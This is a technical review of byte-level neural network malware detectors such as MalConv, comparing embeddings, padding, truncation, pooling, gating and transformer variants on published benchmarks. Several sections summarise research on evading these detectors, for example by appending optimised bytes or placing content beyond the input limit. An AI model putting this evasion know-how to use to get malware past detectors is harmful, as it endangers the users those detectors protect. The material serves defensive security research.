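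The bytes whose vectors stood apart from the rest also activated filters in the next layer, which read 11 bytes at a time. In the small version, one filter responded to a few characters, including C and r, so it detected the names of Windows encryption functions. In the dropout version, one filter responded only to the word "Directory". Versions with more of these isolated bytes had more specific filters but did not detect malware better. The version with the most scattered embedding table did worst on 16.55 million newer files.

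The three tables also show that the learned distances between byte values depend on how the network was trained. The networks had the same design apart from dropout, but different training gave them different distances. Ponte and colleagues accordingly describe the embedding as imposing a distance on values that have none of their own.

### Does the table need to be learned?

Krčál and colleagues reported no difference in performance between their fixed bit code and a table learned in training. Their network came close to the performance of Avast's traditional system with hand-made features on 20 million unpacked files of about half a megabyte.

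One likely reason is that the bit code already lets a filter single out any byte value. If a filter's weights match the signs of the code for 232, its response is highest for 232 and falls by the same amount for every bit that differs. This works for all 256 values, whereas with raw numbers it works only for 0 and 255. Later layers can then combine the responses into whatever groupings are useful. The network from Krčál's group has four convolutional layers for this, while MalConv has one, so the finding may not fully carry over to MalConv.

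Making the table bigger did not help either. Raff and colleagues found that larger embeddings led to more overfitting, although they gave no figures. The table itself is probably not the cause, as it holds only 0.2% of MalConv's parameters. The overfitting may come from the filters, which gain weights with every extra number per byte. Going from 8 numbers to 16 would add about a million weights to the two convolutions.

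Raff and colleagues also credit the learned table with some robustness to small changes in byte values, which exact byte n-grams lack. If two bytes have nearly the same vector, replacing one with the other barely changes any filter's response. This protects only against swaps between bytes with similar vectors. The table may also contain negative numbers, so a byte can lower a filter's response even in networks whose other weights must be non-negative.

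### Distance between bytes, files and behaviours

The distance between two byte vectors applies to one position in a file, while edit distance applies to whole files and ignores which values are involved. Replacing 127 with 128 counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with 0. Adding up the squared distances between vectors at each position gives a way to compare whole files, but the result can be very different from the edit distance. For example, inserting one byte at the front of a file is a single edit, but it shifts every later byte and changes the vector at almost every position.

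Neither measure reflects what a program does, because both treat the file as a string of symbols and take no account of which bytes the processor executes or which ones Windows skips. Replacing 116 with 117 in the right place reverses a test, so the program does the opposite of what its author intended, yet the edit distance is 1 and the bit-code distance is the smallest possible. Adding 1,000 bytes after the last section has an edit distance of 1,000 but usually leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The single byte inserted at the front stops the program from loading, because Windows no longer finds MZ at the start.

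Distance reflects meaning better in images than in programs. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount, a person still sees the same picture, so researchers can define a harmless change to an image by its size, but for programs they have to define it by its effect. Ponte and colleagues therefore distinguish noise added to a model's input features from changes to the program itself that keep it working.

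### Why vectors have gradients and bytes do not

A slope measures how much the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. A byte can't change by a tiny amount, since there is no value between 232 (a call instruction) and 233 (a jump). MalConv's embedding layer looks up each byte's vector in a table, so changing the byte switches directly from one row to another. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) accordingly describes the layer as a non-differentiable mapping.

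The lookup table replaces each byte with a vector of eight numbers that can take any value, and the model's output is differentiable with respect to those numbers. The gradient therefore shows how the verdict would respond to a small change in a byte's vector, and training uses the same calculation to adjust the table. But a small step in the direction that changes the verdict most almost always produces a vector that matches no byte, so it doesn't correspond to any possible file.

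Image models have little or no such gap because brightness is close to continuous. Researchers had already built many gradient-based tests for image models, and the embedding gave them a continuous space in which to apply them to malware detectors. Several of the attacks on MalConv worked in this space.

Other methods from image research needed more changes to work on bytes. One family of defences classifies many randomly noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Adding noise makes little sense for byte values, which are categories, so the versions for programs in Ponte and colleagues' comparison delete or blank out random bytes instead. The benchmark's robustness score is also adapted from image research. It is based on a plot of detection against attack strength, but measures that strength in edit distance.

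### Detectors that treat bytes as brightness

Networks that read bytes as shades of grey can still recognise malware, which suggests that the numerical order of byte values is of some use. Ponte and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with about 11 million parameters, on programs converted to greyscale pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. It reached an F1 of 0.97 on test files, against 0.99 for MalConv. *Deep Learning At The Shallow End* reports 98.2% accuracy in sorting malware into nine classes from a similar input that keeps the bytes in a single line instead of rows.

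Depth explains part of this. The straight-line limit applies to a single filter, and a network with several layers can get around it. With x as the byte value, the three ReLU units in

max(0, x − 231) − 2 × max(0, x − 232) + max(0, x − 233)

give 1 when x is 232 and 0 for every other byte. Reading raw numbers therefore makes the task harder without making it impossible, and the handicap matters most for a shallow network such as MalConv.

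The numerical order of byte values also carries some coarse information. When bytes are shown as grayscale pixels, filler made of zeros is black, plain English text stays almost entirely between 32 and 126, in the darker half of the scale, and compressed or encrypted data looks like noise with an average near 127.5. A network can tell these apart from the texture of a region alone.

Work on resizing fits this explanation. To fit a program into a fixed-size image, software often averages neighbouring pixels. Raff and colleagues objected that this treats byte values as meaningful quantities. Averaging 116 and 232 gives 174, an unrelated byte. Yet Mitu (2026) notes that malware-image networks can stay accurate even after aggressive resizing, and that the reason is unclear. Such networks can hardly depend on exact bytes, so they probably rely on layout and texture.

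Duplicate files can inflate a model's accuracy at sorting malware into families. In *Beyond Raw Bytes*, Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues (2026) found that 1.9 million malicious files in a public collection contained only 720,000 distinct sets of executable code, and that four of these sets accounted for 10% of the files. They then tested MalConvGCT, a 2021 successor to MalConv, with and without the duplicates. Its score for naming the malware family (a correlation, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.790 to 0.600 without them, while its accuracy at telling malicious files from benign ones fell only from 97.6% to 97.0%. Duplicates could have inflated results like the 98.2%, but they are less likely to explain ResNet18's 0.97, which is a detection score.

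The image approach did worst on robustness. ResNet18 scored 0.01 on Ponte and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, and even the two weakest attacks broke it, including one that only overwrites the DOS header. Ponte and colleagues blame the folding of the file into rows, because neighbouring rows hold unrelated parts of the file and a block of inserted content disrupts the convolutions. Reading bytes as brightness may also contribute, but the benchmark can't isolate that effect. MalConv and the Avast-style network both have embedding layers, yet they scored only 0.18 and 0.01.

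Folding the bytes into a picture also makes a filter on that picture equivalent to a dilated convolution, which skips bytes at regular intervals. Raff and colleagues tested dilated convolutions in MalConv. They report in the main text that these did no better or worse than standard convolutions, but in the appendix they report that they did worse.

### Larger vocabularies

Language models usually read text as tokens, which are common strings of characters that each have their own vector. Kurlandski's group applied the same idea to programs. Their method, byte-pair encoding, starts with the 256 single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches 16,384. Every single byte keeps its own token, so no information is lost. Merging happens only within 16-byte blocks, so no token spans two blocks.

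Tokens make inputs shorter, which leaves memory for larger networks. The group's inputs were up to 159 times shorter than the raw files that earlier detectors read. Keeping only the executable code shortened files by up to 20.7 times, and tokens shortened them by a further factor of up to 7.7. Raw machine code compressed much less than the same code translated into readable instructions. The larger vocabulary also requires a larger embedding table. With 384 numbers per token, the table alone holds 6.3 million entries, about six times MalConv's total parameter count.

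The best token-based network reading machine code was only slightly more accurate at detecting malware than MalConvGCT, which read the first million raw bytes. On about 8,000 test files, it reached 97.3% accuracy against MalConvGCT's 97.0%, a difference of about 24 files, and took almost seven times as long per file. Its accuracy was only 90.2% without pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token in unlabelled programs. In a harder task, listing what a malicious program does, the result depended heavily on the network's design. The best of the eight token-based networks reading machine code had an average overlap of 0.453 between predicted and true lists, against 0.322 for MalConvGCT, but the four built on one of the two designs scored almost zero.

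These figures don't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because the two kinds of network differed in design and read different parts of each file. The group also removed packed files and did not consider an attacker who adapts to the detector. Such an attacker matters particularly for tokens, because changing one byte can alter how its 16-byte block splits into tokens, and inserting one shifts the boundaries of every later block in the code.

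Eljamal and Hendawi kept single bytes as the vocabulary and shortened the sequence inside the network, with a convolution at the start and six merging steps between its 12 layers. The network's starting weights, including its byte vectors, came from pretraining on image files. Its validation error fell below their target of 0.1 after about 11 passes through the training data, while a copy that started from random weights stayed higher throughout its 20 passes. The byte vectors learned from images therefore did not prevent the network from learning to read programs, though the faster learning may have come from the other pretrained layers.

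## How are files of different lengths made to fit, and does the filler matter?

During training, a graphics processor handles a batch of files as one table of numbers, with a row for each file. The rows must be equally long, so the software cuts long files at the input limit and pads short ones. MalConv itself doesn't need padding, because its filters can slide along an input of any length and global max pooling always returns 128 numbers.

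Under the original 2,000,000-byte limit, a 300,000-byte file fills 600 windows of 500 bytes each, and padding fills the other 3,400, or 85% of the total. Such a file is not unusually small. In a random sample of 200 malicious files examined in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018), 55% were smaller than half a megabyte.

Each padding symbol takes up as much memory as a byte of real content. Ponte and colleagues train on 64 files at a time. With eight four-byte numbers per symbol, a batch padded to the limit takes 64 × 2,000,000 × 8 × 4 bytes, or about 4.1 gigabytes, before the first convolution.

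Padding each file only to the length of the longest one in its batch takes less computation. Krčál and colleagues grouped files of similar size into batches of 128, and the public code for MalConv's 2021 follow-up does the same. That network reads files of up to 271 megabytes. If a file that large shared a batch with 127 files of 300,000 bytes, 99% of the batch would be padding. Grouping by size also makes padding a poorer clue to a file's length, because the longest file in each batch gets none, even when it is small.

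### Three kinds of filler

The simplest filler is the byte value 0. Kolosnjaji and colleagues padded files this way, and their embedding table has 256 rows, one for each byte value, with none left for a separate padding symbol. *MDEA* (2020), which trained MalConv on 14,288 files, also padded with zeros. Real programs contain long runs of zeros, for example between sections, and a network padded with zeros can't tell such a run from padding.

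Zero is not a neutral value either. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio and colleagues looked for an input that would carry no information for the MalConv trained for EMBER. The network scored a file of zero bytes as malware with 20% confidence, but gave no response to an input made only of its separate padding symbol. They chose the padding input as their baseline.

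Bytes take the values 0 to 255, so the filler is usually 256, which cannot occur in a real file. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) instead shifts every byte value up by one, which leaves 0 free for the filler. A description such as "padded with zeros" can be ambiguous, since zero may stand for a real byte in one implementation and for the filler in another. In secml_malware, a public package for testing malware detectors, each model has its own padding value and a setting for whether to shift the bytes.

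The original MalConv probably used a special symbol as filler. Raff and colleagues did not name the filler in 2017, and the notes to EMBER's MalConv, in a copy posted online by the user cycloevan, list it as unknown. But Suciu and colleagues describe a special padding symbol as part of the original design, and two later papers that share authors with the 2017 one also describe a separate end-of-file symbol.

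One of those papers, *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018), proposed the third filler. It is still a separate symbol, but its embedding stays at zero throughout training. The 2021 follow-up, *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, used it for all its models.

| Network | Input limit (bytes) | Filler |
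| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolosnjaji and colleagues, 2018 | 1,000,000 | Byte 0 |
| EMBER's MalConv, 2018 | 1,048,576 | Separate symbol |
| Suciu and colleagues, 2018 | About 2 million | Separate symbol |
| Fleshman and colleagues, 2018 | 2,100,000 | Separate symbol (256) |
| MalConv follow-up, 2021 | None | Separate symbol with a zero vector |

### What a window of padding adds

Every window made only of padding contains the same symbol 500 times, so a given filter responds identically to all of them. Max pooling keeps only the filter's largest response, so 3,400 such windows have the same effect as one. For example, if a filter gives 0.6 for a padding window and at most 0.4 anywhere in the program, its pooled value is 0.6 whether the file has 300,000 bytes or 1.9 million, and at most 0.4 if the file fills the whole input. The network can therefore learn whether a file is shorter than the limit,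 but the padding windows carry no information about how much shorter.

The window in which the file ends is an exception. If a file has 300,200 bytes, its last window holds 200 bytes of program and 300 of filler, and a filter can respond to that mixture. This reveals where the file ends within the window, but little about its total length.

The filler affects how reliable these clues are. A separate padding symbol makes the end of a file unmistakable. If the filler is byte 0, any window of zeros inside the program produces the same response as padding, so a file that fills the whole input can look padded.

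With a zero vector, every product of a weight and an embedding number is zero, leaving only the two biases. In the notation used earlier for MalConv's gated convolution, the response becomes

h(padding, j) = b(j) × σ(c(j))

If b(j) is 0.2 and c(j) is 0, the response is 0.1. A padded file can then never have a peak below 0.1 for this filter, while a file that fills the input can. With this formula, padding therefore keeps some predictive power, although Fleshman and colleagues expected the zero vector to remove it all. The remaining clue is weak because the filter has no weights that can learn to detect padding. Some versions of MalConv also apply ReLU to the first convolution, and there a filter with a negative bias gives padding a response of exactly zero, the lowest possible.

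Average pooling is much more sensitive to the amount of padding than max pooling. If a filter averages 0.5 over 600 windows of program and gives 0 for 3,400 windows of padding, its overall average is 0.075. Krčál's network uses average pooling, so grouping files by size probably reduced this dilution in addition to saving memory.

### Does the network learn file length?

Suciu's group tested this by adding random bytes to the ends of malicious files. They used EMBER's MalConv, a version trained on 12.5 million files, and a version trained on a "Mini" set of 8,598 files, similar in size to Kolosnjaji's. They randomly picked 400 files from those under 990,000 bytes that a model detected. Adding 500, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 random bytes gave a 0% evasion rate on every model. They concluded that MalConv is immune to random noise and does not learn input size as a feature.

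The result supports the first conclusion better than the second. Even after the largest addition, no file was longer than 1,000,000 bytes, so EMBER's model still had at least 48,576 positions of padding and the other two had about a million. Max pooling gives the same output for one window of padding as for thousands, so the padding's contribution could hardly have changed. Even a network that relied heavily on the presence of padding would have passed this test.

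Fleshman and colleagues found direct evidence that padding can affect the verdict. Their MalConv and a variant with non-negative weights, designed to resist added content, had both learned to treat the end-of-file symbol as slightly malicious. They attributed this to the training data, in which malicious files were shorter on average than benign ones. When they added an unused section to 1,000 malicious files, 0.6% evaded the variant. These were small files, and the new section made up half of each modified file. Random bytes in the section worked as well as optimised ones, so the team attributed the evasions to the loss of padding.

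That explanation doesn't fit the published design very well. A small file that doubles in size is still far below a limit of 2.1 million bytes, so plenty of padding windows remain and their peaks should not change. The window where the original file ended does change, because it now holds new content instead of filler. The extra section would also need an entry in the header, and MalConv is sensitive to that area. Either change could explain why random bytes worked as well as optimised ones.

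Kolosnjaji's group had also tried random bytes, on a network padded with zeros. Suciu and colleagues cite success rates of up to 15% from that experiment, although Kolosnjaji's paper describes random bytes only as "not really effective". The zero padding probably doesn't explain the successes, because most of the files would have kept some padding. The small training set may matter more. Kolosnjaji's networks were each trained on about 6,600 files, and their detection rate averaged 84.68% with a standard deviation of 11.71 points over three random splits, so some files may already have been close to the detection threshold. But Suciu's Mini model was also trained on a small set and had an accuracy of only 0.73, yet random bytes never made it miss a file it had detected.

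### An attack that did not reproduce

The filler might also explain a larger disagreement. Kolosnjaji and colleagues used the network's gradient to choose 10,000 bytes to add to the end of each malicious file, and reported that 60% of the files then evaded their MalConv. Suciu's group implemented the same method and had no successes. The one deliberate difference they named was that their network used a separate padding symbol, while Kolosnjaji's used byte 0.

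The choice of filler could plausibly matter. When byte 0 is the filler, the network learns that byte's embedding partly from the padding at the ends of short files, and content added to a file can contain the same byte. If the filler is a separate symbol, no added byte can match it. But Suciu's group did not train a second copy of the network with zero padding, so their experiment can't show whether the filler was responsible for their results.

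The two studies also differed in input length, with Kolosnjaji's network reading 1,000,000 bytes and two of Suciu's three models reading about twice as many. Kolosnjaji's group split its files at random, whereas Suciu's test files were all newer than the training files. Suciu's own models left out DeCov, the penalty that improved MalConv's accuracy in 2017. Kolosnjaji and colleagues warned that their smaller dataset and shorter input may have made evasion easier.

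Another possible cause is a failed optimisation. Suciu's group found that the method revised every added byte on each pass, and that some bytes cycled through the same values without settling. The group's simpler method, which used the gradient only once, reached an evasion rate of 71% on the model trained on 12.5 million files. The separate symbol therefore did not make that model immune to added bytes, so a failed optimisation is a better explanation than the filler, at least in that case.

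Recent implementations appear to have settled on a separate padding symbol. The parameter count of the MalConv in Ponte's 2026 benchmark fits an embedding table with 257 rows but not one with 256. It is unclear from the count whether the extra row stays at zero, since a fixed row may still be counted. The network from the 2021 follow-up, which Kurlandski's group used for comparison in 2026, was designed to represent padding as a zero vector. Its public code was last updated in December 2020.

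### Why 512 replaced 500

The length of the window matters for the program's own contents as well as for the padding. Windows of 512 bytes line up with the default alignment of a PE file's sections. With 500-byte windows, a section can start at any of 125 places within a window (byte 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 496), because the largest number that divides both 500 and 512 is 4.

Krčál's group was already using 512 in 2018, in a version of the network it labelled MalConv 1.1. The group also measured the effect of alignment in its own network, which shortens the input in five steps, by factors of 4, 4, 4, 8 and 8. The total reduction is a factor of 4,096, which is also a common alignment for sections. The third step is pooling and the others are strided convolutions. When the group changed the convolution strides to 3, 5, 7 and 9, every performance measure fell by roughly 6–10% in relative terms.

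If the pooling stayed the same, the new strides shorten the input by a factor of 3 × 5 × 4 × 7 × 9 = 3,780, which is within 8% of the original 4,096, so the network summarised the file at nearly the same level of detail. The main difference is that sections starting at multiples of 4,096 now fall at 945 different positions relative to the network's strides, instead of one. That supports alignment as the cause, although changing four strides at once may have had other effects. The experiment also used a deeper network with much narrower filters, so it doesn't show how much MalConv gained from the move to 512.

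The change from 500-byte to 512-byte windows also affects where padding begins within a window. Each section's size on disk is a multiple of the alignment, so a file with nothing after its last section normally ends at a multiple of 512. Each 512-byte window then contains only program or only padding, whereas a 500-byte window could contain both, and a filter could respond to the mixture. Mixed windows return when a file has extra bytes at the end, unless the number of extra bytes is a multiple of 512. The 300,000-byte file, for example, fills 585 windows and leaves 480 bytes for the next, which needs 32 padding symbols.

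## Does reading the whole file make detection more accurate?

Truncation discards the bytes beyond a network's input limit, so they can't affect the verdict, while padding discards nothing. Byte-level networks differ widely in how much they cut off, and the table orders six of them by input limit. Most of its figures come from Ponte and colleagues, who retrained four of the networks for their benchmark.

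| Network | Input limit (bytes) | Convolutional layers | Pooling over the whole input | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBDnn | 102,400 | 5 | Maximum and average | 895,275 |
| AvastConv | 512,000 | 4 | Average | 904,697 |
| NGramConv | 512,000 | 1 | Maximum | 17,957 |
| EMBER's MalConv | 1,048,576 | 1, gated | Maximum | About 1 million |
| MalConv | 2,000,000 | 1, gated | Maximum | 1,067,529 |
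| MalConv2 | None | 1, gated | Maximum | About 1 million |

BBDnn is the five-layer network that Coull and Gardner analysed. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 bytes wide, that move one byte at a time. Max pooling after each convolutional layer shortens the sequence, so filters in later layers cover longer stretches of the file. Ponte's version applies global max pooling and global average pooling to the last convolutional layer's output and feeds both results to a dense layer. Coull and Gardner describe the dense layer but no global pooling.

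AvastConv comes from Krčál's group at Avast. Its four convolutional layers have filters 32, 32, 16 and 16 positions wide, and together with a pooling step between the second and third layers they shorten the input 4,096-fold. At each step, the stretch of file behind one position grows by (filter width − 1) times the spacing between positions:

32 → 32 + 31 × 4 = 156 → 156 + 3 × 16 = 204 → 204 + 15 × 64 = 1,164 → 1,164 + 15 × 512 = 8,844

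A position in the last convolutional layer therefore covers 8,844 bytes, about 17 times MalConv's filter window. A 512,000-byte file yields about 125 such positions, each with 192 numbers. Global average pooling averages each of the 192 numbers across positions, and four dense layers use these averages to classify the file.

NGramConv has a single layer of short filters followed by global max pooling and a dense layer. Each filter responds to a short run of bytes, so the network approximates the byte n-gram models that MalConv competed with in 2017. It has 59 times fewer parameters than MalConv but took longer to train. On one Nvidia 4090 graphics card and 600,000 files, NGramConv took 24.0 hours, MalConv 19.5, AvastConv 7.6 and BBDnn 6.0. Ponte and colleagues stopped each run when the validation loss stopped improving, so the number of epochs may also have differed.

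### Why memory set the limits

Longer inputs quickly use up memory during training. BBDnn's first layer outputs 102,390 × 96 = 9.8 million numbers per file, or 39 megabytes at four bytes each, which must stay in memory until the gradient is computed. With an input of two million bytes, the same layer would need 768 megabytes per file, or 98 gigabytes for a batch of 128 files.

MalConv's long stride avoids most of that, but its embedding still uses 32 bytes of memory for every byte of the file. The largest file in EMBER 2018 has 271,082,368 bytes, so its embedding alone would take 8.7 gigabytes. A batch of 128 files padded to that length would take 1.1 terabytes.

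Researchers therefore read less of each file or chose smaller files. Anderson and Roth cut MalConv's input to one megabyte and still needed 25 hours per epoch. Krčál and colleagues trained only on files of up to 512 kilobytes, which their network read in full. As of 2021, Raff, Fleshman and colleagues knew of no later study that had matched MalConv's original two-megabyte input.

### Pooling with a fixed amount of memory

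Raff, Fleshman and colleagues removed MalConv's limit on input length by exploiting max pooling. Standard software needlessly stores the responses that pooling discards, even though their gradient is zero. Skipping them is worthwhile in MalConv, which keeps one value in 4,000, but not in most image networks, where max pooling usually keeps one in two or four.

The team first tried to write a single custom operation that covered everything from the embedding to the pooling. They gave this up because every change to the network would have needed a new operation. Their final method finds the winning windows first and trains on them afterwards:

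1. Split the file into overlapping pieces, each three windows long (1,536 bytes), and run the convolutions over each piece without storing anything for the gradient.
2. For each filter, remember only the highest response so far and its position in the file.
3. After the last piece, copy the 128 winning windows into a new sequence of at most 128 × 512 = 65,536 bytes.
4. Run the whole network on this short sequence in the ordinary way, store the intermediate results and compute the gradient.

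The pieces overlap by one window, so a window that one piece cuts off appears whole in the next. The short sequence contains every filter's peak, so it gives the same output and the same gradient as the full file. For the 271-megabyte file, the search goes through about 265,000 pieces, but the training step handles at most 0.024% of the file. Memory use no longer depends on file length, but search time still does.

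When distant windows are placed side by side, a filter that straddles the join between two of them could, in theory, respond to a pattern that doesn't exist in the file. The team never saw this happen. Pooling each window separately and then pooling the results would rule it out, but joining the windows is faster when several filters peak close together, as they often do in the header, because one shared stretch of bytes can replace several copies.

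Checkpointing, an older technique, saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them to calculate the gradient. It works with any kind of pooling but adds computation. Fixed-memory pooling reduces both memory and computation, but it depends on max pooling. With average pooling, every window receives some gradient, so none can be skipped.

The team compared the versions on EMBER 2018, whose test files are all newer than its training files. The version in the last row adds global channel gating, which lets distant parts of a file interact.

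| Version | Time per epoch | Graphics memory | Accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv, first 2 MB | 21 h 29 min | 128 GB | 91.27% | 0.9719 |
| MalConv, whole file | 1 h 10 min | 1.1 GB | 91.14% | 0.9729 |
| MalConv with global channel gating, whole file | 4 h 5 min | 2.2 GB | 93.29% | 0.9804 |

The new method cut the time to train for 20 epochs from about 18 days to one. It was 18.4 times as fast per epoch while processing 1.4 times as much data, so it was 25.8 times as fast per byte.

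### A near-tie between whole and truncated files

MalConv's accuracy was 0.13 percentage points lower when it read whole files, and its AUC was 0.001 higher. On 200,000 test files, the drop in accuracy amounts to about 260 extra errors on top of roughly 17,500. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues saw no appreciable difference and concluded that their method trains the network as well as the old method did, which the result supports well.

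This comparison is weaker evidence on whether the later bytes matter. Only 14.2% of the files in the collection exceed two megabytes, and both versions read the same bytes of all the others. If the test set has the same share of long files and the truncated network makes mistakes on them at its usual rate, it misclassifies about 2,500 of them, and correcting all of those mistakes would raise overall accuracy by only 1.2 points. The two versions also came from separate training runs, and differences between runs can easily hide an effect of that size.

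Reading the whole file may also have added both useful evidence and false alarms, with the two effects cancelling out. With max pooling, extra windows can raise a filter's peak but never lower it. A two-megabyte input has about 3,900 windows, while the largest file has about 529,000, so a long benign file has many more chances to activate a malware filter by accident. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues did not report accuracy for the long files alone or detection rates at a low false positive rate, either of which would have helped show whether this happened.

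A main reason they removed the limit was that malware authors could evade a truncating detector by placing the malicious content beyond the point where it stops reading. Accuracy on unaltered files also does not measure resistance to this evasion.

Reading the whole file does not guarantee accurate detection. The team also tested two methods that compare whole files using ideas from data compression, which reached accuracies of only 73.43% and 81.97%. Models trained on expert-designed features, several of which also summarise the whole file, had an AUC of 0.996 on the same collection, well above every version of MalConv.

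### Letting distant parts of a file interact

A longer input doesn't remove another limitation of MalConv. Each filter scores a window of bytes without using the rest of the file as context, so that context can't affect which window supplies the filter's peak. This matters when the meaning of one piece of code depends on another. For example, encryption is less suspicious in a program that never accesses the user's files.

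Global channel gating multiplies each window's responses by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a summary of the whole file. The network has two halves, each with its own embedding and gated convolution. The context half reads the file, applies max pooling and a dense layer, and produces the summary g. The feature half computes a list of responses x(t) for each window t. In the tested version, both lists have 256 numbers, one per filter. The gate then works as follows:

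c = tanh(Wᵀg)

gated x(t) = x(t) × σ(x(t) · c)

Here W is a table of learned weights, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If a window's responses match the signs of c, the gate is close to 1 and they pass almost unchanged, but if they have the opposite signs, the gate shrinks them. Max pooling comes afterwards, so the gate can change which window's response is kept.

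A toy example has two filters and two windows. The last two columns give filter 1's response after gating, for two different file summaries.

| Window | Responses before gating | Filter 1 when c = (0.9, 0.4) | Filter 1 when c = (−0.8, −0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption code | (1.2, 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary code | (0.7, −0.6) | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Without the gate, the encryption code would always supply filter 1's peak, because 1.2 is larger than 0.7. The gate lets the ordinary code supply the peak in the second file.

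Attention could learn such interactions too, but it compares every window with every other. The tested network's windows are 256 bytes long and start every 64 bytes, so the largest file has 4.2 million windows, or about 18 trillion pairs. Gating compares each window only with the single summary. With gating, an epoch takes 3.5 times as long as with plain MalConv and uses twice the memory.

Accuracy rose from 91.14% to 93.29%, cutting errors by about a quarter. On a separate collection of PDF files, gating raised accuracy from plain MalConv's 99.16% to 99.42%.

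Raff, Fleshman and colleagues also traced the effect in one malicious program, which contained web addresses used to control it remotely, a list of functions for connecting to the internet, and harmless file-handling functions. Before gating, no filter in the feature half peaked on the internet functions, and afterwards ten did. Filters peaking on the addresses rose from three to six, while those peaking on the harmless functions fell from three to one. The addresses were at least 6,122 bytes from the other two regions, too far for a single window to cover the addresses and either of those regions. The mechanism worked as intended in this file, but it is a single hand-picked example.

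The gain does not prove that reading whole files helps. All three regions in the example lie within the first 22,000 bytes, so a truncated network with the same gate could have connected them, but the team did not report one. The gated version also has twice as many filters as plain MalConv, shorter and overlapping windows, and a second half. The team's automated search had found no benefit from changing the number of filters or the stride in plain MalConv, so the improvement probably comes from the gate or the second half, but they did not test these separately.

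### Average or maximum?

Fixed-memory pooling works only with max pooling, so it made the choice between average and max pooling matter more. Replacing average pooling with max pooling cut AvastConv's score by 20% in Krčál's experiments, but Raff, Fleshman and colleagues doubted that average pooling keeps its advantage on larger files. Their own max-pooling version, trained on files of all sizes, reached an accuracy of 85.8% and an AUC of 0.946.

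They conceded that average pooling might have done better, but argued that accuracy was already too high to allow a 20% relative improvement. Raising 85.8% by 20% would indeed exceed 100%, but Krčál's 20% refers to the area under the curve restricted to false positive rates up to 0.1%, not to accuracy. A network with 85.8% accuracy can still have a lot of room to improve on that measure.

The measure suits a commercial product, which scans far more clean files than malicious ones. Avast therefore tuned its network for very few false alarms, for example by giving each clean file seven times the weight of a malicious one in training. Equal weights cut the same restricted score by 10% but, like max pooling, improved accuracy or the training loss. Max pooling may have lowered the restricted score because a single odd window in a clean file can trigger a false alarm, while under average pooling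 the suspicious pattern has to be strong or widespread.

The two experiments also differed in their training. Krčál's group used 20 million unpacked files and stopped shortly after the third epoch, while Raff, Fleshman and colleagues used 600,000 files and trained for 20 epochs.

Later results for AvastConv are mixed. It beat MalConv by more than two points when Eljamal and Hendawi gave each network the first 50,000 bytes. In Ponte's benchmark, with average pooling and a 512,000-byte limit, it had an F1 of only 0.78 against MalConv's 0.99. But the same design reached 0.97 when trained on files with randomly deleted bytes, so a poor training run may explain the 0.78 better than the pooling does. Settling the dispute would require training both versions on the same files of all sizes and comparing them at a low false positive rate, which neither team did.

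### Byte-level transformers

Standard transformers compare every pair of positions in the input, which seems well suited to programs whose parts depend on one another, but doubling the input quadruples the work. In *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Alam, Raff and colleagues, 2023), a standard one-layer transformer ran out of memory on 8,192-byte inputs, even with 16 graphics processors of 32 gigabytes each.

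Hrrformer, proposed by Alam and colleagues, replaces the pairwise comparison. Attention gives each position three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, and compares each query with every key. Hrrformer instead blends each key with its value into a list of the same length and adds all the blends together. Each query is then used to extract an approximate value from this sum. The more closely this resembles the position's own value, the more weight the position receives. The amount of computation grows in proportion to input length, but the extracted values are noisy because a single list of fixed size represents the entire file.

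*Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection* (2024) introduced HGConv, a convolutional network built on the same blending operation. Both papers use the same test set-up, with 800,000 labelled EMBER files, probably from the 2018 edition given their total size of about a terabyte. The table gives accuracy by input limit.

| Input limit (bytes) | Standard transformer | Hrrformer | HGConv |
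| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 74.87% | 78.06% | 80.66% |
| 1,024 | 86.74% | 88.07% | 91.19% |
| 4,096 | 88.43% | 90.59% | 92.68% |
| 16,384 | Out of memory | 91.03% | 93.56% |
| 65,536 | Out of memory | 90.13% | 93.08% |
| 131,072 | Out of memory | 89.46% | 92.31% |

HGConv was as accurate on the first 1,024 bytes of a file as MalConv was on whole files, and with 16,384 bytes it slightly beat the gated MalConv. Much of the evidence apparently lies near the start of a file. The table doesn't show that MalConv would do as well on such short inputs, since the networks differ in many ways.

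Accuracy also fell when the input grew beyond 16,384 bytes, but the extra bytes themselves may not be the cause. To fit longer inputs into memory, the experimenters halved the batch size each time the input length doubled, from 256 files at 256 bytes to four at 16,384 and one from 65,536 onwards. Very small batches make training erratic. Both networks also average over all positions, so a longer input dilutes any evidence concentrated at the start.

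HGConv's lead has little to do with linking distant code. In the EMBER experiments it had a single layer with filters spanning only 32 bytes, so nothing connected distant regions before the final averaging. It was also faster than Hrrformer, taking 746 seconds per epoch at 16,384 bytes compared with 1,139. Results on general tests of long-input processing were a poor guide to accuracy on EMBER. SGConv was the best of the compared networks on a popular set of such tests but reached at most 88.57% on EMBER.

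Kurlandski and colleagues tried much larger networks. They estimated that a 12-layer Hrrformer of a common language-model size would need 270 gigabytes to store intermediate results for an input of 65,536 tokens, or 78 gigabytes with checkpointing, so they built narrow, deep networks with about 60 million parameters. When the networks were trained to predict missing or upcoming tokens, Hrrformer fell further behind Mamba as inputs grew longer. They suspect that Hrrformer's single sum can't represent so many positions.

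Kurlandski's most accurate detector on machine code was a Mamba network, a non-transformer model that reads tokens in order and updates a running memory. It took 376 hours of GPU time to pretrain and another 41 to train for detection. The gated MalConv took 2.8 hours in total and was only 0.3 points less accurate.

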